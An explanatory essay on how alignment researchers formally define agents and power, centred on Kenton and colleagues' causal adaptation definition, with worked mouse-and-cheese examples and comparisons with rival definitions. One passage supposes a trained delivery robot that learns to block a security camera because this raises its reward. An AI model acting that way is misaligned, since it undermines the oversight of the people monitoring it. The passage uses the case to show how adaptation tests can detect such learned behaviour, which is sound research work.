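# What formal definitions of agent, power and deception revealed about disagreements in AI alignment

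## What a formal definition decides, and the mathematics needed to follow one

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend. Researchers in the field warn that a capable system might become an *agent* with goals of its own, seek *power*, or *deceive* the people supervising it. For years they used these words without exact definitions, until some of them began defining the words mathematically. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave a formal measure of power, and *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defined agents in terms of cause and effect. Others worked on deception, where they had to decide whether a system must intend the false belief it produces. Writing a definition meant deciding cases that the ordinary word had left open, and researchers turned out to disagree about those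 cases.

### Two researchers and a thermostat

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that agents are things that pursue goals. A colleague asks each of them for a test that a stranger could apply. Ana writes that a system is an agent if treating it as wanting something is a good way to predict what it does. Ben writes that a system is an agent if it would act differently once its actions had different effects. They try their tests on the thermostat in the corridor. Treating it as wanting the corridor at 20 degrees predicts it very well, so it passes Ana's test. For Ben's, they imagine an electrician rewiring the heater so that it cools the corridor. The thermostat goes on calling for the heater whenever the corridor is cold, which now makes the corridor colder, and it never changes course. It fails. (The rewired heater comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose own verdict on thermostats turns on whether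 one counts the designers as part of the system.)

Ana and Ben have a hidden disagreement, meaning that they accept the same informal sentence but their exact definitions give different verdicts on the same case. Their earlier conversations would not have revealed it.

People have also disagreed openly about thermostats, though the famous dispute was about beliefs, not goals. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is sometimes correct to ascribe beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine. The philosopher John Searle found this absurd. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reproduces, he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was fine. Searle and McCarthy at least knew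 that they disagreed, because Searle rejected a sentence that McCarthy accepted.

### Replacing a vague word with an exact one

Ordinary words have clear cases and unclear ones. Nearly everyone calls a human an agent and refuses to call a rock one, but most people have never had to decide about thermostats. A formal definition has a domain, the class of objects to which it applies, and it determines whether the word fits each object in that domain. If thermostats are in the domain, the definition classifies them even if its author never thought about them. But a definition that applies to causal models covers a thermostat only after somebody has modelled it, and two people who share a definition can still disagree about the model.

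The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one", a phrase from his 1950 book quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*. The encyclopedia's example is the word "planet". Until 2006 astronomers had no binding definition, and they were unsure whether to call some newly found bodies orbiting the Sun planets. The International Astronomical Union then required that a planet orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition settled the doubtful cases, and Pluto was no longer classed as a planet.

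Carnap judged an explication by its similarity to the old concept, its exactness, its fruitfulness in stating laws and building theories, and, last in importance, its simplicity. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, the new concept need not agree with the old one on every case. It may settle indeterminate cases and even overturn clear ones, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish because this was useful for their research. A vague word therefore has no single correct explication, but one explication can serve a given purpose better than another, and several can coexist for different purposes.

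Carnap's work includes an example of one word covering two exact concepts. When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean it in an absolute sense, that the probability of *H* given the evidence, written P(*H* | *E*), lies above some fixed threshold. They may also mean it in an incremental sense, that the evidence has raised the probability of *H*, so that P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*). Suppose the threshold is 90 per cent and a positive test raises the probability of a rare disease from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. The test confirms the disease incrementally but not absolutely. Carnap conceded that he had failed to keep the two senses apart in parts of his book's first edition. Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible principles about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other one, but this result depends on mixing principles about absolute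 confirmation with principles about incremental confirmation.

Peter Strawson objected that to replace a concept is only "to change the subject", which leaves the problem people had with it unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems came from the imprecision of ordinary language, so losing the original problem was sometimes a gain. Strawson's objection still has some force in alignment, because the warnings that prompted the definitions use the ordinary words. One such warning is that AI systems will seek power. A theorem about POWER, the formal quantity defined by Turner and colleagues, supports that warning only to the extent that POWER matches what people were worried about.

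In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), on an essay by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, McCarthy complained of a "Socratic inquisition" that demands a verdict on belief in arbitrary states of the world. He argued that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that anyone who applies them beyond those theories has to improvise, because the common understanding does not determine a unique answer there. McCarthy meant this as a defence of the loose concept, but it also explains hidden disagreements rather well, since two careful people who improvise separately have no reason to reach the same answer.

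### When a difference between definitions matters

Some of these differences are only about words. David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree over a sentence wholly because they disagree about what some word in it means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves on the trunk so that the trunk stays between them, and onlookers argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, then behind it, then on its left. Once the onlookers see this, they have nothing left to argue about. Hidden disagreements are the reverse case, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement, where people appear to agree on a sentence because they understand a key word in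 it differently.

Chalmers proposes testing whether a dispute is only about words by banning the disputed word. If the parties can still state something they disagree about, and that disagreement isn't itself about words, the dispute is substantive. For disputes of the form "What is X?", he replaces X with two subscripted terms, one for each answer. Ana's notion becomes agent₁ and Ben's becomes agent₂. Both will then accept that the thermostat is an agent₁ but not an agent₂. They also both expect it to keep calling for the rewired heater and would install it the same way, so their disagreement about thermostats was only about the word "agent".

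Chalmers's other tool is to ask "what turns on this?" In alignment, a difference between definitions is substantive if it changes a prediction about what some system will do, or if it changes a safety measure, such as which systems developers test, restrict or refuse to build. Otherwise it is verbal. Chalmers draws the line slightly differently. He grants that the meaning of a word can matter a great deal in law or in a contract, as when somebody has to settle whether an act counts as murder, but he would still call that dispute verbal, only not *merely* verbal. The test above counts it as substantive because people act differently depending on the answer.

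The test is rough. Chalmers offers his methods as heuristics, not as a mechanical procedure, and he points out that many disputes are partly verbal and partly real. In those cases, the parties would do better to separate out the real disagreement and argue about it on its own. Wrongly dismissing a dispute as verbal also does harm, because the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) observes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*.

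### Structural causal models and interventions

The causal definition of an agent uses a structural causal model to describe what depends on what. The model is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables and random influences from outside the model.

As a small example, let *O* be the outdoor temperature, set by the weather, *H* the state of a heater (1 for on, 0 for off) and *R* the temperature of a room. A controller reads *O* and sets *H* = 1 if *O* is below 13 degrees, and *H* = 0 otherwise. The room's temperature is *R* = *O* + 10*H*. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation contains it, so its arrows run from *O* to *H*, from *O* to *R* and from *H* to *R*.

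When it is 8 degrees outdoors, the heater is on and the room is at 18. When it is 18 outdoors, the heater is off and the room is again at 18. Somebody who saw only those two days might conclude that the heater does nothing, but an intervention shows its effect. Intervening on *H* means replacing its equation with a fixed value, written do(*H* = 0) when that value is 0, and leaving every other equation unchanged. On the cold day, the model then gives a room at 8 degrees, so the heater was adding 10.

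A *soft* intervention replaces an equation with another equation rather than a constant. Rewiring the heater, for example, changes the room's equation to *R* = *O* − 10*H*. When it is 8 degrees outdoors, the heater comes on and the room falls to −2 if the controller keeps its rule. The three equations don't determine whether the controller would keep its rule, because the rule is a fixed part of the model and nothing in the model can change it. Kenton and colleagues add variables for the rules themselves.

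### Influence diagrams

An influence diagram, which Kenton and colleagues call a "game graph", is a causal graph for a situation in which someone makes a choice. Chance variables, drawn as circles, follow equations as before. Decision variables, drawn as squares, have no equation because the decision-maker chooses the rule. Utility variables, drawn as diamonds, measure how well things go for the decision-maker, who tries to maximize the expected sum of these variables. An arrow into a square, usually dotted, marks information the decision-maker has when choosing.

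*Discovering Agents* uses the example of a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, which is the decision *D*. The ground is icy, so its position *X* matches its choice with probability 0.75, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The utility *U* is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if not, and the diagram is *D* → *X* → *U*. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left gets it with probability 0.30, so a mouse that maximises utility chooses right.

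Suppose the probability that the cheese is on the right changes to 0.1. If the mouse has already settled on its rule and doesn't know about the change, it still goes right and now finds cheese 30 per cent of the time. If it learns of the change before settling on a rule, it goes left and finds cheese 70 per cent of the time again. Kenton and colleagues call the first change a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention, where a policy is the collection of decision rules that a decision-maker follows. Their definition of an agent depends on this difference.

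Anyone who draws a square for the mouse's decision and a diamond for its utility has already assumed that the mouse is an agent. Kenton and colleagues complain that people often assume this without much justification, and they want experiments to show where the squares and diamonds belong.

### Markov decision processes and optimal value

The formal measure of power uses another model, the Markov decision process (MDP), which suits a system that acts repeatedly. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving to each state after taking a given action in a given state. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every state, and a policy assigns an action to every state. Later rewards are weighted by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t*.

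The value of a policy from a starting state is the expected total of discounted rewards,

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

where s₀ is the starting state and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. The optimal value of a state is the highest value that any policy can reach from it.

A robot is in a hallway with reward 0. If it goes left, it enters a room with reward 3, then shuts down permanently after one step and gets reward 0 from then on. If it goes right, it enters a room with reward 1, where it can stay forever. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, going left is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and going right is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1, so the optimal value of the hallway is 1.5 and the best policy ends in shutdown. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 2.7 and going right is worth 9. The best policy switches at γ = 2/3, though the rooms and rewards are the same.

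Optimal value thus depends on the state, the reward function and the discount rate. Turner and colleagues interpret it as the ability to achieve one particular goal from that state, and their POWER measure averages it, after some rescaling, over many goals. Optimal value also assumes the best possible policy. A trained system may follow a much worse one, and Turner and colleagues leave the step from optimal policies to learned ones to future work.

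### Two informal ideas that later authors made exact

The worry behind the measure of power goes back to Stephen Omohundro in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. An action or resource is instrumental to a goal if it helps to achieve that goal. The thesis is that some actions and resources are instrumental to a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. In Atari games, staying alive helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to see new things. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet into computing equipment in order to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Sceptics, among them Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell, have suspected that such stories project human drives onto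 machines. Bostrom's wording leaves open which goals the range covers, how to weigh one goal against another, and what makes a pursuit likely.

Several definitions of an agent draw on the intentional stance, which Dennett (1981) describes in *True Believers*. One can predict a thing's behaviour from its physical make-up, or from what it was designed to do, as most people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance instead treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" really does have beliefs and desires. He excludes a lectern, even though one could correctly predict that it will stay still by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there,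 because we could already predict this without the stance. He includes the thermostat, but as about the most degenerate case of any interest. He insists that the observer chooses whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work is a perfectly objective fact. He does not say how much predictive gain is enough, or what baseline to measure it against. His test is how well the strategy predicts the thermostat's behaviour, with no separate requirement that the thermostat respond when its actions begin to have different effects.

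## Agents defined as systems that would adapt their policy

For Kenton and colleagues, a system counts as an agent only if it would respond when its actions began to have different effects. They draw on Dennett's idea that agents act for reasons, choosing an action because they expect it to lead to something they want. For example, a firm may set a certain price because it expects that price to maximise its profit. If the firm learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, it would probably charge a different one. Kenton and colleagues contrast the firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock's size doesn't depend on the pipe's, so if the pipe were wider, the rock would be no bigger and water would run past it.

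The firm and the rock may both do the best thing possible, so observing their behaviour isn't enough to tell them apart. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose the adaptation definition. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects on the world. Stating this precisely requires a causal model in which a decision rule can respond to a change elsewhere.

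### A variable for every rule

In a *mechanised* structural causal model, each object-level variable is paired with a mechanism variable. The object-level variable represents something that happens in the system, and the mechanism variable represents the rule by which it depends on its causes. The model of the mouse on the ice has three such pairs. The mouse's decision *D* is paired with its decision rule. Its position *X* is paired with the slip parameter *p*, the probability that the mouse ends up on the side it chose. Its utility *U* is paired with the cheese parameter *q*, the probability that the cheese is on the right.

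Every mechanism variable has an arrow to its own object-level variable. Arrows also run between object-level variables, as in any causal graph, and Kenton and colleagues allow them between mechanism variables too. An arrow from *p* to the decision rule means that the mouse would follow a different rule for some other degree of slipperiness. Arrows between mechanism variables may form a loop, since in a game each player's rule can depend on the other's, but arrows between object-level variables may not.

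Causal modellers usually leave such arrows out. They rely on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing the rule for one variable neither changes the rule for another nor gives any information about it. In the classic example, some countries have more high ground than others, but the physical law that makes high places colder is the same in all of them. The principle fails for the mouse, whose decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be. Kenton and colleagues conclude that it fails wherever agents help to produce the data, which probably includes sociological data and the data that AI systems generate while learning by trial and error.

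A change now counts as an intervention on a mechanism variable if the mouse can learn about it before settling on a rule, and on an object-level variable if it comes too late for the mouse to adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse on the three squares repeatedly and letting it learn only from earlier trials. If the experimenter changes *q* for all trials, the mouse can learn this, and the experimenter can observe its new rule once its behaviour has settled. If the experimenter intervenes in just one trial after that, the mouse cannot adapt. Measuring a rule exactly would take infinitely many trials.

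An arrow into a decision rule can look mysterious, because the cheese comes after the decision. Kenton and colleagues explain the arrow using a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The payout rule affects the reward in the first round, and the program learns from that reward, which affects its policy in the second round. Dropping the first round's choice and reward from the graph leaves a direct arrow from the payout rule to the later policy. Merging the two rounds then leaves a single payout rule with an arrow to a single policy. The arrow summarizes ordinary learning and doesn't mean that a later event affects an earlier one.

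### When the mouse changes its mind

If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by going where it meant to go and finding the cheese there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left. The probability is

P(cheese | right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*),

and choosing left gets the cheese the rest of the time. With *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9 this gives the 0.70 that makes right the better choice, and lowering *q* to 0.1 makes it 0.30, so the mouse should go left.

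Now let *p* = 0.25, so the mouse usually slides the opposite way from its choice. If the cheese is probably on the right, choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so the mouse should choose left to slide right. If the cheese is probably on the left, it should choose right.

| | Cheese probably right (*q* = 0.9) | Cheese probably left (*q* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
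| Mouse usually goes where it chose (*p* = 0.75) | 0.70, so choose right | 0.30, so choose left |
| Mouse usually slides the other way (*p* = 0.25) | 0.30, so choose left | 0.70, so choose right |

The numbers are the probabilities of finding the cheese after choosing right. Subtracting the probability for left from the probability for right gives (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). Right is therefore best when *p* and *q* are both above one half or both below it, left is best when they are on opposite sides, and the two choices are equally good when *p* or *q* is exactly one half. A mouse that knows both parameters will respond to both, but not to every change in them. If right is best when *q* is 0.9, it is still best when *q* is 0.8, so an experimenter who tried only that change would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

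### Terminal edges

The mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake, and about its position only because that affects whether it gets the cheese. Both *p* and *q* have arrows to the decision rule, so the arrows alone don't show this difference. Kenton and colleagues label some arrows *terminal* to mark what an agent values for its own sake.

To test the arrow from *p*, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and makes sure the mouse knows it. Setting *q* = 0.5 does this by making each side equally likely to have the cheese. The difference between right and left becomes (2*p* − 1) × 0 = 0 whatever *p* is. The mouse then has no reason to respond to the ice, so the arrow from *p* disappears, which means it is not terminal.

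For the arrow from *q*, there is nothing to disconnect, because no other variable in the model depends on the cheese, so the mouse goes on responding to *q*. A terminal edge must pass one more check, in which the experimenter disconnects the decision from its effects. Setting *p* = 0.5 does this by making the mouse equally likely to end up on either side whatever it chooses. The difference between right and left is then zero again, so the mouse stops responding to *q*, as the check requires, and the arrow from *q* is terminal.

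In general, an arrow from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V* is terminal if *V*'s mechanism still responds when *W* has no further effects, but stops responding when *V* has no further effects. Suppose the smell of cheese pulled the mouse to one side, as a magnet pulls a nail. The side it went to would depend on *q* even on ice so slippery that its choice made no difference to its position. The mouse would be responding to the cheese, but not in order to get it, so the arrow wouldn't be terminal. In *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, a shorter account for a general audience, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give only the condition on *W* and warn that the description is rough. Under that condition alone, the mouse pulled by the smell would count as an agent.

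### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into a procedure that builds an influence diagram from experimental results. For each ordered pair of variables, the experimenter varies the first, holds all the others except the second fixed, and checks whether the distribution of the second changes. If it changes under any setting of the rest, the diagram has an arrow from the first to the second. The mouse model has six variables, so there are thirty ordered pairs to check. The procedure then applies the two disconnection tests to every arrow between mechanisms and labels the terminal ones.

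The last step classifies the variables and needs no more experiments. A variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows, followed in either direction, connects their mechanisms. The mouse example has one terminal arrow, from *q* to the decision rule, so *D* becomes a square and *U* a diamond, and both belong to one agent. If *X* causes *Y*, *Y* causes *Z* and none of the three rules responds to the others, the procedure finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal graph.

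Kenton and colleagues also give the reverse procedure, which converts an influence diagram into a mechanised graph. Under their assumptions, converting a diagram to a mechanised graph and back returns the same diagram. Converting a mechanised graph to a diagram and back recovers the original graph only under further conditions, because a mechanised graph can contain arrows that have no counterpart in an influence diagram.

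Running the procedure on a real system would take a lot of computation. In a forum discussion, Kenton guessed that the computation needed to find the arrows grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but before ruling out an arrow, the procedure as written has to try every combination of settings of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. He and his colleagues mention faster methods that could replace it. Tom Everitt, a co-author, wrote in the same discussion that the work's main value is conceptual and that the existence of practical algorithms is almost irrelevant to it.

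The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out correctness instead makes it the utility. They find all three answers reasonable. Two people who share the definition can therefore disagree about whether the thermometer is a decision, and each can be right about their own model.

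### The theorem and its assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that if a system really consists of agents with decisions and utilities, and if five assumptions hold, their procedure recovers exactly the right influence diagram. In plain terms, the assumptions are:

- Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, causal paths from its decisions to its utilities tie them all together, and no two agents share a utility.
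- Agents play a best response to every mechanism intervention. Whatever rules the experimenter imposes, every agent finds out and picks the decision rule that maximises its expected utility, given the rules that the other agents follow.
- When several decision rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one, so it never switches for no reason.
- Only the mechanisms of decisions have terminal arrows coming in.
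- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its causes.

The proof starts with any decision that has a path to one of the agent's utilities. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that the utility is 1 if the agent picks option 1 and 0 if it picks option 0. The agent picks option 1. Then the experimenter reverses the rule for the utility, and the agent, playing its best response, switches to option 0. For the mouse, this amounts to removing the ice and moving the cheese from one side to the other. The switch establishes an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, every option is equally good and the agent stops switching, so the arrow is terminal.

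The proof uses best responses at every step, and real systems will often fall short of them, but the theorem doesn't always need them. For example, a mouse that likes the right-hand side might leave it only when the chance of finding cheese by going right falls below 0.4. With *p* = 0.75, it would wrongly stay on the right at *q* = 0.4, where the chance is 0.45. But at *q* = 0.1 the chance is 0.30, so it would go left and the experimenter would find the arrow. A mouse that never learned anything about the cheese would be a more serious problem, because the experimenter couldn't distinguish it from the rock. Kenton and colleagues give looser conditions under which their procedure still finds a decision, one of which is that the agent's policy can respond to the changes. Under these conditions alone, the procedure may also report decisions where there are none.

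The theorem also assumes that the system consists of agents and chance variables, and that only decisions respond for the sake of their effects. It shows that the experiments would find ideal agents where they exist. No theorem of this kind could settle whether everything that adapts should be called an agent, because that is a question about the definition.

Kenton and colleagues regard most of the assumptions as fairly harmless, but give two cases that break the assumption about paths and shared utilities. One is an assistance game, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but can learn about them only by watching the human. Because the human and the robot have the same utility, the procedure connects all their decisions through it and identifies a single agent, even though they choose separately and know different things.

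In the other case, an agent's decision affects its own utility only through somebody else's expectations. Suppose a town council sets a fine for dropping litter and cares only about clean streets. Pedestrians know the council's policy but not the fine on a given day. The council's policy changes how pedestrians behave, and so how clean the streets are. But the procedure tests the council's rule while holding the pedestrians' rule fixed, so the fine has no effect on the streets. It therefore classifies the council's decision as chance and identifies only the pedestrians as agents. This gap is serious because threats, promises and deterrents all work through what other people expect. Kenton and colleagues leave open how to extend the procedure to such cases, and which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

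*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later essay by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues from the same research group, treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It claims exact criteria for finding decisions and utilities only for ideal game-theoretic players. For other systems, it suggests measuring how fast a system adapts, how well it does afterwards compared with how it would have done without the change, and how wide a range of changes it can handle. A person can adapt to cold quickly by putting on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. On this view, a human is more of an agent than a fish, and a fish more than a thermostat. This seems closer to ordinary usage, but it loses the yes-or-no answer that made the original definition easy to test.

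### Compression, target states and the influence of the future

Kenton and colleagues compare their definition with several earlier ones. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. Their method compares two explanations of a system's behaviour. On the device explanation, the system has a fixed reaction to each situation. On the agent explanation, it pursues a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

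P(agent | behaviour) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*_d),

where *M*ₐ is the probability of the behaviour averaged over possible goals, and *M*_d its probability averaged over possible tables of reactions.

The experiment used a triangle moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle headed straight for the magenta balloon, the calculated probability that it was an agent was over 99 per cent. The probability was near zero when the triangle ran in circles or turned whenever it met a wall. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have sufficed, still counted as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach.

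Kenton and colleagues describe this approach as a test of how well a goal compresses a system's behaviour, and they make two objections to it. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, a description of what it does is already so short that no goal can shorten it. The method also uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

Applying the formulas for the triangle to the mouse, with two actions instead of four, supports both objections. Suppose the cheese is probably on the right and the mouse goes right in all *n* trials. This record has probability 1/(*n* + 1) under both the agent explanation, with cheese as the goal, and the device explanation, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half however many trials are observed. The same is true of a rock that stays put in every trial when staying put happens to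 be best.

But the outcome changes if the world changes during the record. Suppose the cheese is probably on the right for ten trials and probably on the left for the next ten, and the mouse switches sides at once. The agent explanation gives this record a probability of 1/21. If the mouse can't see the cheese, the device explanation has no observation to account for the switch, and it gives the record a probability 184,756 times smaller. That factor is the number of ways to arrange ten rights and ten lefts. The mouse is now almost certainly an agent, though this result depends on which devices one allows, since a device that remembered where it had found cheese would explain the record much better. Orseau and colleagues can therefore detect the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues look for if it happens while they are watching, whereas Kenton and colleagues require the experimenter to cause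 it.

The two definitions conflict over AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. Orseau and colleagues consider its policy network, which can pick strong moves without searching ahead. They think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network, because "it wants to win at Go" is a very short description, while a mechanical one would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. Under the adaptation definition, a trained network that no longer learns is generally not an agent.

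Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grid worlds. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also relies on the intentional stance and reports experiments in more complex environments.

Flint's 2020 proposal, which Kenton and colleagues also discuss, starts from a whole system rather than an agent inside it. He calls a part of the universe an optimising system if it moves predictably towards a small set of target states. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is an optimising system, but it isn't an agent under the adaptation definition, because it would roll downhill whatever the consequences of reaching the bottom. Kenton and colleagues object that Flint doesn't specify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggests a further property, that the system can be redirected, but they don't see how this would identify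 the decisions in a causal graph, since intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

The definition closest to that of Kenton and colleagues comes from Scott Garrabrant. His *Saving Time* (2021), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agency as time travel, because an agent lets the future affect the past. The agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so the model comes before the choice and the real consequences come after it. Kenton and colleagues see the same pattern in their arrows from *p* and *q* to the mouse's decision rule, because these arrows run against the order of events.

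The two definitions could still give different answers for a bandit algorithm that only repeats whatever has been rewarded. It adapts when the rewards change, so it passes the adaptation test, but it has no model of the future, so it isn't an agent on a strict reading of Garrabrant. The gap may be smaller for systems that adapt well in many different conditions. According to a 2024 result by Everitt and Jonathan Richens, a system needs a causal model to generalise robustly when its circumstances shift.

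## Which systems count as agents, and two diagrams read in different ways

### Thermostats and their designers

A finished thermostat is not an agent under the adaptation definition, because it doesn't change its behavior when the heater is rewired. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built it to turn the heater on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because that larger system would have adapted.

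The same reasoning extends to living things. When Kenton and colleagues presented their definition on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant decides to fight because it wants to save its queen. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, much as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He also said he wanted to think more about "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would be proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify.

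A drawback of counting the creation process is that almost anything made or chosen on purpose becomes part of an agent. If a plumber had picked the rock in the pipe out of a heap, the rock and the plumber's choosing would together be an agent, because the plumber would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe. From this classification we learn that somebody selected the rock for its effect, but not what the rock will do next.

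### Trained policies after training stops

In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more reward. Developers then usually freeze the policy, meaning they stop adjusting it. Kenton and colleagues hold that a frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it won't change when its actions begin to have different effects. They do count the training process as an agent, because retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy.

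Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient. But they argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so anyone who wants to detect goal-directed behaviour will often have to examine that process. Suppose a trained delivery robot blocks a security camera on its route. The shortest path might happen to block the camera, or the robot might have learned to block it because doing so raised its reward. An engineer could retrain the robot in a copy of the building where blocking the camera doesn't affect the reward. If the new robot leaves the camera alone, the original robot had learned to block it for the reward. Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test for this kind of directed influence, and the test works even though the robot itself doesn't count as an agent.

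But the frozen policy is the system that developers release and people fear. Kenton and colleagues say they want to recognise agents partly because goal-directed behaviour can become harmful outside the conditions designers anticipated. That harm would come after release, when training may have stopped.

The training process can also have a different goal from the policy it produces, because a system trained on a reward may not adopt that reward as its own goal (Ward, 2025, *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*). Suppose the cheese is on the right in every training trial, and the mouse learns to go right. If the experimenter moved the cheese and trained the mouse again, it would learn to go left, so a test of the mouse together with its training would identify the cheese as the utility. But without further training, the mouse will go right wherever the cheese is, so anyone who relied on this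 result would wrongly expect it to look for cheese. The defence of Kenton and colleagues therefore seems sound when the question is why a policy behaves as it does, but much weaker when the question is what the policy will do in unfamiliar conditions.

People who want to regulate AI systems tend to care about what a system will do. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) cites *Discovering Agents* as one of many accounts of agency, but instead proposes measuring three features of a system's behavior: how rigidly it keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it can proceed without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approach fails. A frozen policy could score highly on all three.

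### Language models that adapt without new weights

A large language model (LLM) produces text one piece at a time, and an LLM agent is a program that lets an LLM use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while people use it. But if a user writes that a command that used to save a file now deletes it, a competent model will stop using it to save files.

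Kenton and colleagues applied their definition of an agent to reinforcement-learning policies, so we have to infer from it whether a language model is an agent. The answer depends on what counts as the model's policy. If the policy is the whole mapping from conversations to next actions, the user's message didn't change it, and the model is not an agent. If the policy is the rule the model follows from that message onwards, the message did change it, and the model may be an agent.

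Recent authors describe language models in both ways, though most are asking other questions. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), on whether LLM agents investigate their surroundings, describes the mapping as fixed during use, with only the input text varying. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs fully characterises how an LLM works, and that randomness in its outputs doesn't amount to choice. But Keshet is asking about moral responsibility, and he requires an agent to make commitments and to have intentions that don't derive from people, so a system could pass every test of adaptation and still not meet his requirements.

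Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, adopt the definition of Kenton and colleagues and expand it into three conditions. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes, so as to maintain or improve its performance. They exclude the thermostat because it can't adapt. They credit LLMs with "contextual" adaptation, which leaves the parameters unchanged, and contrast this with a robotic gripper that updates its parameters after failed grasps. (They rate LLMs lower on representing outcomes, where they find only correlations between prompts and responses.)

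Their third condition requires a system to adapt its behaviour, whereas the original definition requires it to adapt its policy. For the mouse, the two are equivalent, and Kenton and colleagues use both words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise gives "improving a policy" as the reinforcement-learning term for adapting to new information. But a frozen language model can change its behaviour while its policy, in the strict sense, stays the same, so whether it counts as an agent depends on which word the definition uses.

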